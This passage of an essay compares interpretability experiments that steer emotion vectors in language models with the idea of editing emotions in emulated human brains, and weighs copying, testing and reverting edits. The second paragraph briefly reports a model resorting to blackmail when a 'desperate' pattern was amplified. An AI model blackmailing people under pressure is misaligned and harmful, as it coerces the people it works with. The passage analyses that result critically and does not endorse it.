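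Goldenberg and Gross think even the word "functional" is too strong. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and they argue that the vectors do none of this. They also think the vectors' consistency suggests concepts rather than emotions, because Lindquist's analysis found no consistent brain region for each emotion. This argument is weaker, because brain scans may miss consistent circuits. Their point about attention is good, but researchers could test it by measuring whether adding the "afraid" vector changes which parts of a message influence the model most. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also concludes that the evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

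The model learned from human writing, where desperate characters often take extreme measures. Adding the "desperate" pattern may make it continue the story as a writer would, so its blackmail may reflect how people describe desperation more than how desperation works. The experiments therefore don't show which emotion a firm could safely remove from an emulated brain. They do show that researchers can adjust one internal pattern by degrees, compare the same system with and without the change, and then undo it.

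### Copying, testing and reverting

An emulation would allow the same kind of experiment on a working copy of a human brain. A firm could compare an edited copy of Cameron with an unedited one, which nobody can do with Cameron herself. It could weaken fear by 10%, 20% and 30% in different copies to see whether concern for others fell gradually or suddenly. If a copy became careless after an edit and careful again when the programmer reversed it, the edit probably caused the carelessness. The programmer could also record individual cells to see which circuits had changed, which could help settle the dispute between Barrett and Panksepp.

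Testing combinations would be much harder. Hanson's thousand useful tweaks could be paired in 499,500 ways, and two edits that were harmless separately might be harmful together. Tests on copies of one clerk would also be weak evidence about her colleagues, as Brewer's experiment with autistic adults suggested. And each experiment could create copies that suffered, particularly if the edit went wrong.

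Both methods of reverting an edited worker have drawbacks. Restoring the state saved before the edit erases what she has learned since. Reversing the edit in the running worker keeps that learning, but it also keeps any habits and loyalties she formed while edited. Suppose she spent a year without guilt and became used to deceiving customers out of their money, which neither method would return. Restoring her guilt might make her stop, or she might already have found excuses.

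No number of copies would show directly whether a feeling had gone. The clerk will tell her employer that she is calm whether an edit has removed her dread or only cut its connection to what she says and does. Recordings of her simulated cells could distinguish the two cases only if somebody already knew which activity was the dread.
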